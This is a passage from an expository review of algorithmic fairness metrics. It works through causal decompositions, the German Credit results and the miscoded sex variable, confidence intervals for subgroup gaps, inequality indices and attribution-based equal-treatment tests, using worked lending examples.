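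The correction also requires an accurate estimate of the effect of rents on savings. If more members of B live in the south and employers underpay members of B, the average difference in savings between north and south includes the effect of their lower wages. That difference might be 12 thousand, which would overstate the effect of rents.

Even with a causal graph, someone has to decide which variables are resolving and which are proxies. Two analysts who agree on the whole graph can disagree about how to classify neighbourhood, just as they can disagree about which features are "legitimate" in conditional statistical parity.

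### Direct, indirect and spurious parts of a gap

Plečko and Bareinboim divide the gap in approval rates into parts with different causes. A *direct effect* runs from group to decision without passing through other variables. An *indirect effect* runs through *mediators*, which are variables, such as savings, that group affects and that affect the decision. A *spurious effect* comes from *confounders*, which are common causes of both group and decision, such as hometown.

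One way to calculate the parts is to start with group B's approval rate and move to group A's in three steps. The columns show the uniform lender under both explanations for savings, and then the reversing lender, which approves high savers from A and low savers from B.

| Approval rate | Uniform, group affects savings | Uniform, common cause | Reversing, group affects savings |
|---|---|---|---|
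| B's applicants as they are | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The same people with the same savings, treated as members of A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The same people if they had been in A | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| A's applicants as they are | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Direct, indirect, spurious (points) | 0, 10, 0 | 0, 0, 10 | 0, 10, 0 |

Each part is the difference between one row and the next, so the three add up to the gap of 10 percentage points. In symbols, with W for savings:

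direct = P(D(A, W(B)) = 1 | B) − P(D(B) = 1 | B)

indirect = P(D(A) = 1 | B) − P(D(A, W(B)) = 1 | B)

spurious = P(D(A) = 1 | A) − P(D(A) = 1 | B)

D(A, W(B)) is the lender's decision about someone it treats as a member of A but who has the savings they would have as a member of B. *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) gives the same sum but subtracts the last two parts, because it measures them from A to B.

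The reversing lender's direct effect is zero even though it uses group in every decision. If it treated B's applicants as members of A, 50 high savers would gain loans and 50 low savers would lose theirs, so the average would stay the same. An analyst who reported only the three averages could not tell this lender from the uniform one.

The direct and indirect effects can also depend on the order of the steps. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) defines the indirect effect by changing the mediators first. If B's applicants had the savings they would have as members of A, only 40 percent would have low savings, and the reversing lender would approve just that 40 percent. The indirect effect becomes −10 points and the remaining direct effect +20. For the uniform lender, both orders give the same result.

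Plečko and Bareinboim apply the split to a simplified version of the Berkeley admissions data, in which men's admission rate was 14 percentage points higher than women's. In their model, 70 percent of men and 50 percent of women apply to science departments. Those departments admit 80 percent of applicants, arts and humanities departments admit 10 percent, and neither considers sex. This gives overall admission rates of 59 percent for men and 45 percent for women. The whole gap is indirect because it comes from department choice. A university where both sexes chose the same departments but men had a 14-point advantage in each would have the same overall gap, but all of it would be direct. Records of department choice would distinguish these two universities, as long as nothing unrecorded influenced both department choice and admission.

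### What can data settle?

A causal quantity is *identifiable* if the data and the causal graph together determine its value. The net gain of 10 loans is identifiable if group affects savings and there are no confounders. Even then, the number of changed decisions is identifiable only if the analyst also assumes something like "being in A never lowers savings".

Researchers distinguish three levels of causal question: what an analyst would observe, what would happen after an intervention, and what would have happened to the same people in other circumstances (a counterfactual question). Plečko and Bareinboim cite an earlier result, the *causal hierarchy theorem*, that observational data alone almost never determine the answers to counterfactual questions, no matter how much is collected. Even an experiment that randomly assigned people to communities would show only the 60 and 50 percent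 rates. It would leave the range from 10 to 90 unchanged, because nobody can observe the same person's savings in both communities.

Analysts therefore have to add assumptions, and Plečko and Bareinboim tried to keep these few. Their *Standard Fairness Model* sorts variables into four sets: the protected attribute, confounders, mediators and the outcome. The analyst doesn't need to know how the variables within a set affect one another. For COMPAS, Plečko and Bareinboim treat age and sex as confounders, and prior offences, juvenile offences and the degree of the charge as mediators between race and the prediction.

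Using the model normally means assuming that the data include every important confounder. If the bank had recorded hometowns, it would have found equal savings between the groups within each town and attributed the overall gap to hometown. Without hometowns, the same gap looks like an effect of group membership. Equal rates within each town would also appear if being in A raised some people's savings and lowered those of equally many others.

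*Sensitivity analysis* measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change a conclusion. Schröder and colleagues use a parameter Γ (gamma), which is 1 when there is no hidden confounding and increases with its strength. For two groups of equal size, a Γ of 1.5 allows a hidden trait to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times as common in one group as among all applicants. In the example, 60 percent of group A and 50 percent of all applicants come from the prosperous town, a ratio of 1.2. For the poor town, the figures are 40 and 50 percent, a ratio of 0.8. A Γ of 1.5 therefore allows for the hometown explanation, and an analyst who considers confounding of that strength plausible cannot rule out an effect of zero.

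Schröder and colleagues also trained classifiers to keep the worst case within these bounds small. The table gives the estimated bounds for one synthetic dataset with a hidden confounder, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Causal fairness, assuming no hidden confounders | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
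| Causal fairness, allowing for hidden confounders | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

The middle row's direct effect varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so its advantage over ordinary training is uncertain. In a second test, on a survey of US prisoners, an ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white drug offenders than for white ones, while the robust model predicted similar sentences for both groups. Nobody knows the true causal effects in that survey, and similar average predictions are better evidence of approximate statistical parity than of causal fairness.

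The bounds are guaranteed to contain the true effect only if Γ is large enough, and the analyst has to choose Γ from knowledge of the field or from rough comparisons with recorded variables. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) presents similar tools for counterfactual fairness and applies them to law school data and a survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service. Schröder and colleagues note that Kilbertus's approach allows for hidden confounding only between features, while their own also covers confounders that affect the protected attribute.

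Rho and colleagues avoid choosing a strength. Their algorithm finds causal graphs that could have produced the data, and the analyst discards those that contradict what experts know. For each remaining graph, the algorithm samples many models that fit the data and calculates the fairness measure in each, which gives a range. On the COMPAS data, they found a positive spurious effect on the score for African-American defendants compared with everyone else, and a negative direct effect of being older. A spurious effect means that race and the score share causes, so part of the racial gap would remain even if the tool's developers removed every effect of race on the score. If the search misses the true graph, the range may not contain the true value.

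### Does counterfactual fairness reduce to statistical parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) prove in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. If changing someone's group never changes their prediction, the prediction depends only on background factors. They assume that these factors are independent of group, so predictions must have the same distribution in every group, which is demographic parity. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for a model of the Berkeley admissions without confounding, so a failure of parity in that model shows that counterfactual fairness fails.

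The independence assumption is essential. In the hometown example, the uniform lender is counterfactually fair but approves 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other, because hometown is a background factor related to group.

Rosenblatt and Witter's other theorem derives counterfactual fairness from statistical parity. They take any predictor that satisfies statistical parity and define each person's background factor as that person's prediction. Changing someone's group then does not change the background factor, so the prediction stays the same.

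Silva replies that this treats a mathematical construct as a real characteristic of the person. Suppose a lender approves the half of each group with the most savings. The lender can define "being in the richer half" as a fixed background trait, but whether an applicant from B would have been in the richer half of A depends on how their life would have gone. By the formula for changed decisions, approval rates of 50 percent in both groups are consistent with either no decisions changing or all of them changing.

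Silva's own counterexample uses a score that measures savings relative to the applicant's group:

score = (savings − group average) / group standard deviation

If savings are normally distributed, this score has the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies parity. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between people's savings as members of A and their savings as members of B. Someone with a score of 2 in B would have an average score of 2ρ in A, with a variance of 1 − ρ². If ρ is 1, everyone would have the same score in either group, and the predictor is counterfactually fair. If ρ is 0.5, this person's score in A would average 1, and a lender with a threshold of 1.5, who approves them in B, would have had only about a 28 percent chance of approving them in A. No experiment can measure ρ, because that would require observing the same people as members of both groups.

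The theorems conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a predictor with statistical parity can violate counterfactual fairness once someone has specified a causal model. Their result applies when the analyst may choose the model freely, which lets the analyst justify almost anything. Silva acknowledges that the two conditions can coincide under strong assumptions. The savings equation above is an example, because each person's value of U would be the same in either group. If U is also independent of group, subtracting each group's average savings satisfies both conditions.

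That overlap matters in practice because much of the published work uses simple models of this kind. Rosenblatt and Witter compared three methods from *Counterfactual Fairness* with two simple ones that rescale predictions within each group, and found the simple ones fairer, more accurate and faster on several datasets. A weakness of the comparison is how it implements one of the three methods, which should use only features that the protected attribute does not affect. Such features are rare, so Rosenblatt and Witter used every feature except the protected attribute, which is fairness through unawareness. Silva objects that counterfactual fairness was designed to replace that approach.

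### Can race or sex be a cause?

All causal metrics require an answer to what would happen if someone's race, sex or religion were different. Some critics think this question often has no clear meaning. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann make this objection about sex. Rosenblatt and Witter report a related conclusion by Kasirzadeh and Smart, that counterfactual fairness may require an incoherent theory of social categories.

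The argument assumes that race consists of many things, which may include ancestry, appearance, neighbourhood, family history and how other people treat someone. A causal graph draws some of these as effects of race. But if they are part of what race is, an intervention cannot change race first and these things afterwards, just as changing whether a shape is a triangle cannot come before changing how many sides it has. The distinction between direct and indirect effects would also fail, because it depends on separating race from its consequences.

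Silva calls a version of this argument an "old favorite zombie" and denies that complexity prevents race from being a cause. Silva repeats a jibe that several statisticians who hold the opposing view have worked for a testing company, which has an interest in denying that race affects test scores, but this doesn't answer the argument. Silva also refers readers to other work on the effects of composite variables. This is a better reply, since researchers do study the effects of things like poverty that have many components. However, they usually have to specify which component they mean, and a graph with a single node labelled "race" doesn't identify one.

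Kilbertus and colleagues describe interventions on race or gender as hard to conceptualise and impossible to carry out in a randomised trial, and recommend intervening on proxies instead. For example, a researcher can change the name on a loan application and observe the result. This shows how a lender responds to a sign of race, which is often what a discrimination case is about. It doesn't show how race affected the applicant's wages and savings over 20 years, because changing the name leaves both as they were.

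Plečko and Bareinboim defend causal models partly because US courts can require evidence of a strong causal connection in discrimination cases. The connection they cite is between an organisation's practice and the statistical disparity it causes. A court could therefore find that a minimum savings rule reduced lending to group B without deciding whether belonging to B causes anything.

For the uniform lender, the objection raises the question of when an applicant's community changes. If an applicant from B joined community A on the day they applied, their savings would be the same and no decision would change. If they had grown up in A, they would have had different schools, jobs and perhaps parents, and some of those differences might make it odd to call them the same person. An analyst who reports that 10 decisions would change has to say which of these changes they mean.

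## Do the groups of metrics agree about the same classifier?

Constructed examples show that fairness metrics can disagree, but not how much they disagree about a real classifier. Verma and Rubin applied 16 of their 20 fairness definitions to one classifier trained on the German Credit dataset. The dataset has 20 attributes and a good or bad credit label for each of 1,000 past borrowers.

### One classifier, sixteen definitions

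The classifier used logistic regression, which estimates a probability from a weighted sum of features. Verma and Rubin trained it on 90 percent of the records, tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times with different test records. One feature combined gender with marital status. The dataset appeared to contain no single women, so Verma and Rubin compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women.

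| Information used | Metric | Men | Women | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Base rate (implied by the other figures) | 0.69 | 0.65 | Not judged |
| Decisions alone | Statistical parity (approval rate) | 0.81 | 0.75 | Fail |
| Decisions and some features | Conditional statistical parity | 0.46 | 0.49 | Pass |
| Decisions with labels | Equal opportunity (false negative rate) | 0.14 | 0.14 | Pass |
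| | Predictive equality (false positive rate) | 0.70 | 0.55 | Fail |
| | Equalized odds | Both rates above | Both rates above | Fail |
| | Predictive parity (PPV) | 0.73 | 0.74 | Pass |
| | Conditional use accuracy equality (PPV above, NPV here) | 0.49 | 0.63 | Fail |
| | Overall accuracy equality | 0.68 | 0.71 | Pass |
| | Treatment equality (false negatives per false positive) | 0.56 | 0.62 | Fail |
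| Scores with labels | Equal conditional frequencies; calibration within groups | Good only at high scores | Good only at high scores | Partial pass for both |
| | Balance for the positive class | 0.72 | 0.72 | Pass |
| | Balance for the negative class | 0.61 | 0.52 | Fail |
| Similarity | Swap test | 8.8% of decisions change | (both groups together) | Fail |
| | Swap test without gender as a feature | 0% change | (both groups together) | Pass |
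| | Lipschitz condition, with distance based on age | Up to 6.7% violate it | (both groups together) | Fail |

Verma and Rubin did not test the four causal definitions. They illustrated them on a small causal graph that they drew themselves.

The classifier passes some label-based metrics and fails others, and the same is true of the metrics that use scores and those that use similarity, so much of the disagreement is between metrics with the same inputs. It passes equal opportunity and fails predictive equality because it predicted repayment at similar rates for men and women who repaid, but more often for male defaulters than for female ones. Similarly, men and women who repaid had the same average score, but male defaulters had a higher average score than female defaulters.

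Men's higher base rate appears to explain only about one of the six percentage points between men's and women's approval rates, although Verma and Rubin attribute the failure of statistical parity to it. By their figures, if the classifier had approved 70 percent of female defaulters, as it did male defaulters, the women's approval rate would have been 0.65 × 0.86 + 0.35 × 0.70, or about 80 percent. The classifier's different treatment of male and female defaulters explains the rest of the gap.

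The women's lower base rate reduced their PPV, but their lower false positive rate raised it by about as much, so PPV was almost equal for women and men. Both differences raised the women's NPV, so it was higher than the men's. Overall accuracy was similar because most borrowers repaid, so differences among defaulters had little effect on it.

The swap test compares how the classifier treats each applicant and a copy of that applicant with the opposite gender, which is information that none of the group rates contain. For the Lipschitz test, Verma and Rubin instead made copies that differed from the applicants in age by 5 to 25 years, so the classifier's failure on that test concerns age, not gender.

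### How large is a minor gap?

Verma and Rubin passed gaps of up to 0.03 as "minor" and failed gaps of 0.06 or more, without stating a cutoff in advance. With no tolerance, conditional parity, predictive parity and overall accuracy would fail too. With the common tolerance of 0.1, statistical parity and balance for the negative class would pass, but the false positive rate and NPV would still fail.

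Two rows of the table are hard to interpret. A group's overall approval rate is an average of its rates at each combination of the chosen features, so conditional rates of 0.46 and 0.49 can't apply to everyone when the overall rates are 0.81 and 0.75. They must describe only some applicants, but Verma and Rubin don't specify which. The other rates in the table imply treatment equality ratios of about 0.44 for men and 0.47 for women, which differ from the reported ratios. Averaging the ratios from ten small test sets might explain the difference.

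Verma and Rubin also drew a wrong conclusion from the second swap test. When they retrained the classifier without gender, no decisions changed, so they inferred that no other feature was a proxy for gender. But a classifier that doesn't receive gender passes the swap test even if it uses proxies for gender.

### The miscoded sex variable

The comparison between men and women has a more basic problem, which is that nobody can recover a borrower's sex from the data, because single men share a code with women who were not single. Verma and Rubin used the original release of the dataset, donated by Hofmann (1994), whose documentation gives the wrong meanings for some codes. Ulrike Grömping described the errors in a 2019 report, and a corrected release, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), documents the shared code.

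Verma and Rubin read that shared code as "married or divorced female". They read another code as "married male", but it stands for single women in the corrected code table. Their 142 "men" were therefore 50 divorced or separated men and 92 single women, and their 310 "women" included both sexes.

The errors are in the documentation, so they don't affect the classifier's calculations. The figures still compare two real sets of borrowers and illustrate how metrics can give different results for one classifier. The swap test still shows that the code affected decisions. But none of the results supports a conclusion about gender.

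Some of the figures also depend on the mix of loans in the sample, which has 700 good and 300 bad loans because defaulters were deliberately oversampled. Oversampling doesn't change the true and false positive rates on average, but it does change the predictive values. If one borrower in 20 defaulted in each group, the same error rates would give PPVs of 96 and 97 percent, and the gap in NPV would shrink from 14 percentage points to about 4.

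*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) calls experiments that extract sex from German Credit "noisy at best", but researchers have continued to publish them. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2022) uses the variable to test for gender discrimination, and *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) divides the borrowers into men and women.

### Do metrics cluster by the information they use?

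Another way to study agreement is to train many classifiers and see which metrics rise and fall together. *Fair Enough* does this for 26 classification metrics on seven datasets, including German Credit. The researchers trained logistic regression models with and without two methods for reducing bias, and repeated each test 25 times. They then grouped the metrics into seven clusters using the absolute values of the rank correlations between them.

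| Metrics in the cluster | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference, disparate impact, average odds difference, and gaps in true positive, false positive and false negative rates | D, G for the first two; D, Y, G for the others |
| Gaps in overall error rate and in the share of refused people with a positive label | D, Y, G |
| Gaps in the share of approved people with a negative label | D, Y, G |
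| Average absolute odds difference, bias amplification | D, Y, G |
| Three measures of inequality between individuals | D, Y |
| Six measures of the same inequality between groups | D, Y, G |
| Overall approval rate | D |

The inequality measures give each person a "benefit" of 2 for a wrong approval, 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong refusal, then calculate how unequal these benefits are.

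The clusters don't follow the grouping by information. Statistical parity, which needs no labels, is in the same cluster as the error rates, while metrics that need labels are spread over six clusters. Simple algebra explains why parity and error rates move together. If two groups have the same base rate p, then:

gap in approval rates = p × gap in true positive rates + (1 − p) × gap in false positive rates

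When p is 0.5, this is exactly the average odds difference.

However, two correlated metrics can still give different results for every classifier. Suppose the bank keeps approving 80 percent of repayers and 30 percent of defaulters in group A. In group B, both rates are lower by the same amount, d, which changes each time the bank retrains its classifier. The average odds difference is d. If 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B repay, the gap in approval rates is d + 0.10. The two metrics are perfectly correlated, but they always differ by 0.10, so they can never both be zero.

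*Fair Enough* also reports whether each dataset was fair by each metric, usually with a tolerance of 0.1 for differences and 0.2 for ratios. The share of metrics by which a dataset was unfair ranged from 23 percent for student grades to 77 percent for survival on the Titanic. Agreement within clusters was high, partly because of the tolerances. On German Credit, four of the six measures of inequality between groups had median values of 0.003 or less, even though approval rates differed by 16 percentage points. Measures on such a small scale will almost always pass with a tolerance of 0.1. German Credit is also rated fair on the gap in true positive rates but unfair on the gap in false negative rates. Those two rates add up to 1, so their gaps are always the same size and at least one of the ratings is wrong.

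A classifier can improve on one cluster of metrics and get worse on another. On the COMPAS data, one method for reducing bias cut the median gap in approval rates from 0.26 to 0.05, while the gap in the share of approved people who had a negative label rose from 0.04 to 0.14. An analyst who checked only the first cluster would have missed this increase.

Anahideh, Nezami and Asudeh (2021) found that correlations between metrics depend on the data and the type of classifier. They studied 16 group metrics on four datasets with five types of classifier. They trained 1,000 classifiers in each of 30 rounds, varying the mix of groups and labels in the training data to produce different degrees of bias. Correlations between metrics were generally weaker for neural networks than for simpler models, so representing the full set took more metrics. Clusters of metrics found with logistic regression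 may therefore not apply to other classifiers.

They found a strong negative correlation between equal opportunity and the difference in false negative rates, and mistakenly warned that improving one would worsen the other. The two gaps are the same size with opposite signs, so closing one closes the other.

Neither clustering study included causal metrics or compared the swap test with group metrics, so we can't tell from their results whether those groups of metrics agree with the rest in practice.

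A more recent index, proposed in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026), is meant to measure disagreement directly but is less informative. It is zero when metrics agree, and the paper reports values of about 1.1 for a face recognition system, with people grouped by the first letter of their names. In the published example, accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate all rank the four groups in the same order from best to worst. The index's formula gives about 0.91 for those figures, but only about 0.02 for the same classifier if the error rate replaces accuracy. The index can therefore count metrics as disagreeing merely because higher values are better for some and worse for others.

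### Separating disagreement from sampling error

Two metrics can also appear to disagree by chance. If a bank tests its classifier on a sample of applicants, another sample would give slightly different rates. Suppose a rate is r₁ among n₁ people in one group and r₂ among n₂ people in another. The *standard error* of the gap, which measures its typical random variation, is approximately:

√(r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂)

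A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap. Here n₁ and n₂ include only the people the rate covers, such as defaulters for a false positive rate.

Verma and Rubin gave no intervals, but the dataset provides enough information to calculate them roughly. The table assumes that every record served once as a test case, and it uses Verma and Rubin's names for the groups.

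| Rate | "Men" counted | "Women" counted | Gap | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 142 | 310 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |
| True positive rate | 97 | 201 | 0.00 | −0.08 to 0.08 |
| False positive rate | 45 | 109 | 0.15 | −0.01 to 0.31 |
| PPV | 115 | 232 | −0.01 | −0.11 to 0.09 |
| NPV | 27 | 78 | −0.14 | −0.36 to 0.08 |
| Accuracy | 142 | 310 | −0.03 | −0.12 to 0.06 |

Every interval includes zero, so chance could explain each failure. The passes are just as uncertain, since the true positive rates could differ by 8 percentage points in either direction. The gap in false positive rates is 0.15 and the gap in true positive rates is 0, but even the difference between these gaps has an interval from about −0.03 to 0.33. The calibration results are even weaker. Among people with a score of about 0.1, all the "men" and 30 percent of the "women" had good credit, but the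 classifier refused only about 27 "men" in total, so very few "men" can have had such low scores.

The swap test is less vulnerable to this problem. A single changed decision proves that the classifier used the code, and a larger sample is needed only to estimate how often decisions change.

The COMPAS data cover thousands of people, and the disagreement between metrics there is clearly not just sampling noise. The gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants is 22 points, with an interval of about 19 to 25, and the gap in PPV is 4 points, with an interval of about 0 to 8. When base rates differ, the impossibility results also guarantee some disagreements, however much data is collected.

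Small subgroups are much harder to judge. Suppose a bank approves 60 percent of 950 applicants but only 25 of the 50 applicants in a subgroup. The gap is 0.10 and its standard error is √(0.24/950 + 0.25/50), or about 0.072, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.24. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the subgroup, so more data on everyone else would hardly help. Error rates are even less certain. If 20 of the 50 would repay and the bank approves 16 of them, the true positive rate is 80 percent, with a margin of error of about 18 points.

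Even if the bank's true approval rate for the subgroup were the same 60 percent as for everyone else, a gap of more than 10 points would appear by chance about one time in six. With ten independent subgroups of this size, the chance of at least one such gap would be about 80 percent.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of statistical parity that adapts to subgroup size. The analyst counts approvals and refusals inside and outside the subgroup. If all four counts are at least 30, the method uses a *Wald test*, which checks whether an interval like those above includes zero. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation, which starts with no strong assumption about the approval rates, updates them with the four counts, and draws many plausible pairs of rates to obtain a range for the gap.

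In the example, 25 approvals is below the limit, so the Bayesian method applies. It gives almost the same range, from about −0.04 to 0.24, and finds no violation. If the bank had approved only 20 of the 50, the range would be about 0.06 to 0.33, and the method would find a violation.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculated how extreme a result must be before the test can detect it. If a classifier refuses half of all applicants, the test can detect a higher refusal rate in a subgroup of ten only if at least nine are refused. If it refuses 90 percent of applicants, the subgroup must have at least 35 people, even if all of them are refused. Ferrara (2026) calls the sizes below such limits a "no-power zone" in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*.

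A subgroup in that zone can't fail the test, however badly the classifier treats its members. Ferrara and colleagues define a violation as a statistically significant gap, but the absence of a significant gap is not evidence of equal treatment. In large samples, even a small gap can count as a violation, such as approval rates of 50 and 50.5 percent with 100,000 people in each group. Reporting the interval avoids both problems, because readers can see which gaps are plausible and judge whether they matter.

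Similar tests exist for other metrics. Hurlin and colleagues express statistical parity, equalized odds and several others as statements that two variables are independent, sometimes among people with the same label or similar scores. They use a chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if the variables were independent. For the constructed example, with 60 and 50 approvals per 100 applicants, the statistic is 2.02, below the 5 percent cutoff of 3.84.

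On German Credit, these tests rejected fairness when the scoring model used the supposed gender variable. Without it, most models passed, but some highly non-linear ones still failed. Because the variable was miscoded, these results apply only to the variable as coded and aren't evidence about gender. Tests of different metrics can also give different results because one metric covers fewer people, so a significant gap in approval rates and a non-significant gap in NPV don't prove that the two gaps differ.

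Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, turned statistical testing into a measure of bias. They take two groups' error rates, ε₁ and ε₂, as exact and ask how many people a test would need to detect the difference:

N = ½ × ((z_α + z_β) / (arcsin √ε₁ − arcsin √ε₂))²

The two z values depend on how often the analyst will accept a false alarm or a missed difference. A smaller N indicates more bias, because a larger gap takes fewer people to detect. With the settings they used, detecting the gap between approval rates of 81 and 75 percent would take about 810 people per group, far more than Verma and Rubin had.

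Three measures of bias disagreed about the same classifier in published results for five face recognition classifiers. For white faces, its true positive rate was 95.78 percent for women and 98.78 percent for men. It was the least biased of the five by the difference in error rates, the second least biased by N, and the most biased by the ratio of error rates. All three measures use the same two error rates and treat them as exact, so neither missing information nor sampling error can explain the disagreement.

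## Which metrics fit badly into this grouping, and what other groupings exist?

An analyst can settle most disputes about where a metric belongs by listing the inputs needed to compute it and ignoring its name and purpose. Under this rule, some metrics move to another group, and a few need an input that none of the six groups includes.

### Disputed cases

| Metric | Usual place | What an analyst needs | Better place |
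|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information between group and decision | Causal reasoning | D, G | Decisions alone |
| Parity averaged over all thresholds | Probabilities and actual outcomes | S, G | Decisions alone, widened to include scores |
| Conditional statistical parity | Decisions alone | D, G, some features, and a judgement that they are legitimate | Closest to similarity |
| Swap test ("causal discrimination") | Similarity | X, G and the classifier itself | Similarity |
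| Generalized entropy index | Varies | D, Y | Decisions with labels |

*Mutual information* measures how much a person's decision reveals about their group. Hort and colleagues include a version called the *prejudice index*:

PI = Σ P(d, g) × ln[P(d, g) / (P(d) × P(g))]

The sum covers every combination of decision d and group g. In the constructed example, 30 percent of all applicants are approved members of group A. If approval were unrelated to group, that share would be 0.55 × 0.50, or 27.5 percent. Summing over the four combinations gives an index of about 0.005. The index is zero exactly when the groups' approval rates are equal, so it is another measure of statistical parity.

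Hort and colleagues list the index among causal metrics because researchers use it to measure indirect discrimination, which works through features other than the protected attribute. But the uniform lender's index is 0.005 whether group membership affects savings or hometown affects both group membership and savings. The survey's formula also uses the symbol for the true label, although the text describes predictions. If the index were computed from true labels, it would be a dataset metric, and its value in the example would be 0.020.

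The average parity gap over all thresholds and the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance*, which is the largest gap at any threshold, both require scores but no outcomes. This distance is 0.10 for the pooled score and 0.60 for the group-specific score. At a threshold of 0.7, the group-specific score would approve 60 percent of group A and nobody from group B.

Conditional statistical parity compares approval rates among people who share certain features. Those features act as a rough similarity measure. If the feature is income, for example, people with the same income count as alike and everyone else as different. Castelnovo and colleagues point out that conditioning on the label instead gives equalized odds, so the same formula can belong to different groups of metrics.

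Despite its other name, the swap test needs no causal graph, but the analyst must be able to run the classifier on altered records. When only past decisions are available, Castelnovo and colleagues suggest comparing every person in one group with every person in the other, multiplying the difference in their decisions by e^(−distance), and averaging the results. If people with the same level of savings are at distance 0 and others at distance 1, the reversing lender scores 0.50 and the uniform lender 0.18. This substitute ranks the two lenders correctly, but the uniform lender doesn't score zero even though it ignores group membership.

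### Inequality between individuals

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, borrowed a measure of income inequality to decide which of two unfair classifiers is worse. They replace income with the benefit described earlier, which runs from 0 for a wrong refusal to 2 for a wrong approval and can be written b = D − Y + 1. The *generalized entropy index* for n people with average benefit μ is:

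GE(α) = 1/(nα(α − 1)) × Σᵢ [(bᵢ/μ)^α − 1]

The analyst chooses α, which sets how much weight large benefits get. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes the *Theil index*. *Impacts of Individual Fairness on Group Fairness* (2022) lists the axioms behind the measure. One is that moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one must lower the index, as long as the first person remains better off.

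In the loan example, 30 people have a benefit of 2, 150 have 1 and 20 have 0. The average is 1.05, and with α = 2 the index is 0.112. The calculation uses neither a similarity measure nor group membership. Speicher and colleagues call this individual fairness because people who deserve the same outcome should receive the same outcome, so people are compared by their labels. The uniform and reversing lenders have the same index because they make the same number of each kind of mistake.

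The index is also the exact sum of inequality between groups and inequality within them. The average benefit is 1.00 in group A and 1.10 in group B, so the between-group part is 0.001, about 1 percent of the total. Speicher and colleagues warn that reducing this part can increase the total. For example, if the bank approved ten more defaulters from group A, both groups would have an average benefit of 1.10 and the between-group part would fall to zero, but the index would rise to 0.120.

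Much of what the index measures is inaccuracy. Speicher and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers that judge ten people. The first makes four mistakes and has an index of 0.2, and the second makes six and has an index of 0.3. Half of each classifier's mistakes are wrong approvals. With that balance and α = 2, the index is always half the error rate.

Its inputs can also change. To measure statistical parity, Speicher and colleagues set the benefit to 1 for any approval and 0 for any refusal, so the calculation no longer needs labels.

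### Comparing explanations

Some metrics compare the reasons for decisions. Their main input is *feature attributions*, numbers for how much each feature raised or lowered a person's prediction. A common kind is the *Shapley value*. The calculation starts from the average prediction and adds the person's features one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the prediction when that feature is added, averaged over every possible order. A person's Shapley values add up to the difference between their prediction and the average.

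Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, define *equal treatment* as attributions that are statistically independent of group. Their test, the Equal Treatment Inspector, has three steps:

- Train the classifier on one part of the data, unless it already exists.
- Calculate attributions for a second part, and train another model, the inspector, to predict each person's group from them. The inspector doesn't receive the protected attribute.
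- Measure the inspector's AUC on a third part. A value reliably above 0.5, the level of chance, is a violation.

The two savings lenders, which have the same value on every oblivious metric, show what this adds. Suppose an applicant from group A with high savings applies to the reversing lender, whose overall approval rate is 55 percent. Revealing savings first changes the expected rate to 50 percent, because the lender approves high savers from only one of two equally large groups. Revealing group first leaves the rate at 55 percent, and revealing savings next raises it to 100 percent. The attribution to savings is the average of its two changes, −0.05 and +0.45, which is +0.20.

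| Attribution for savings | Uniform lender | Reversing lender |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, high savings | +0.45 | +0.20 |
| Group A, low savings | −0.55 | −0.30 |
| Group B, high savings | +0.45 | −0.25 |
| Group B, low savings | −0.55 | +0.25 |

At the uniform lender, the inspector's AUC is only 0.55, which reflects the gap in approval rates. At the reversing lender, each attribution occurs in only one group, so a flexible inspector could reach an AUC of 1. Logistic regression, which Mougan and colleagues used for their inspectors, would do no better than chance here because the average attribution is zero in both groups.

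Mougan and colleagues proved that equal treatment implies statistical parity, since attributions that are independent of group add up to predictions that are too. The reverse doesn't hold, because differences in attributions can cancel out. Suppose a bank adds points for income to points for savings and approves anyone with more than 60:

| | Income points | Savings points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
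| Group A | 30 or 50 (half each) | 20 | 50 or 70 |
| Group B | 20 | 30 or 50 (half each) | 50 or 70 |

The bank approves half of each group. If repayment depends only on the total, every oblivious metric that compares the groups is equal across them. But the average applicant has 30 points for each feature, so savings lower the score of everyone in group A by 10 points and of no one in group B. The inspector can identify every applicant's group.

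This bank applies one formula to everyone, and the difference between the groups is in the applicants' finances. Ferrara, one of the co-authors, therefore goes too far in writing that an inspector that beats chance proves the model treats the groups differently. In a score that adds up weighted features, each feature's attribution is its weight multiplied by the person's distance from the average. The inspector can therefore pick up a difference between the groups in any feature the bank uses, including one that most people would consider legitimate.

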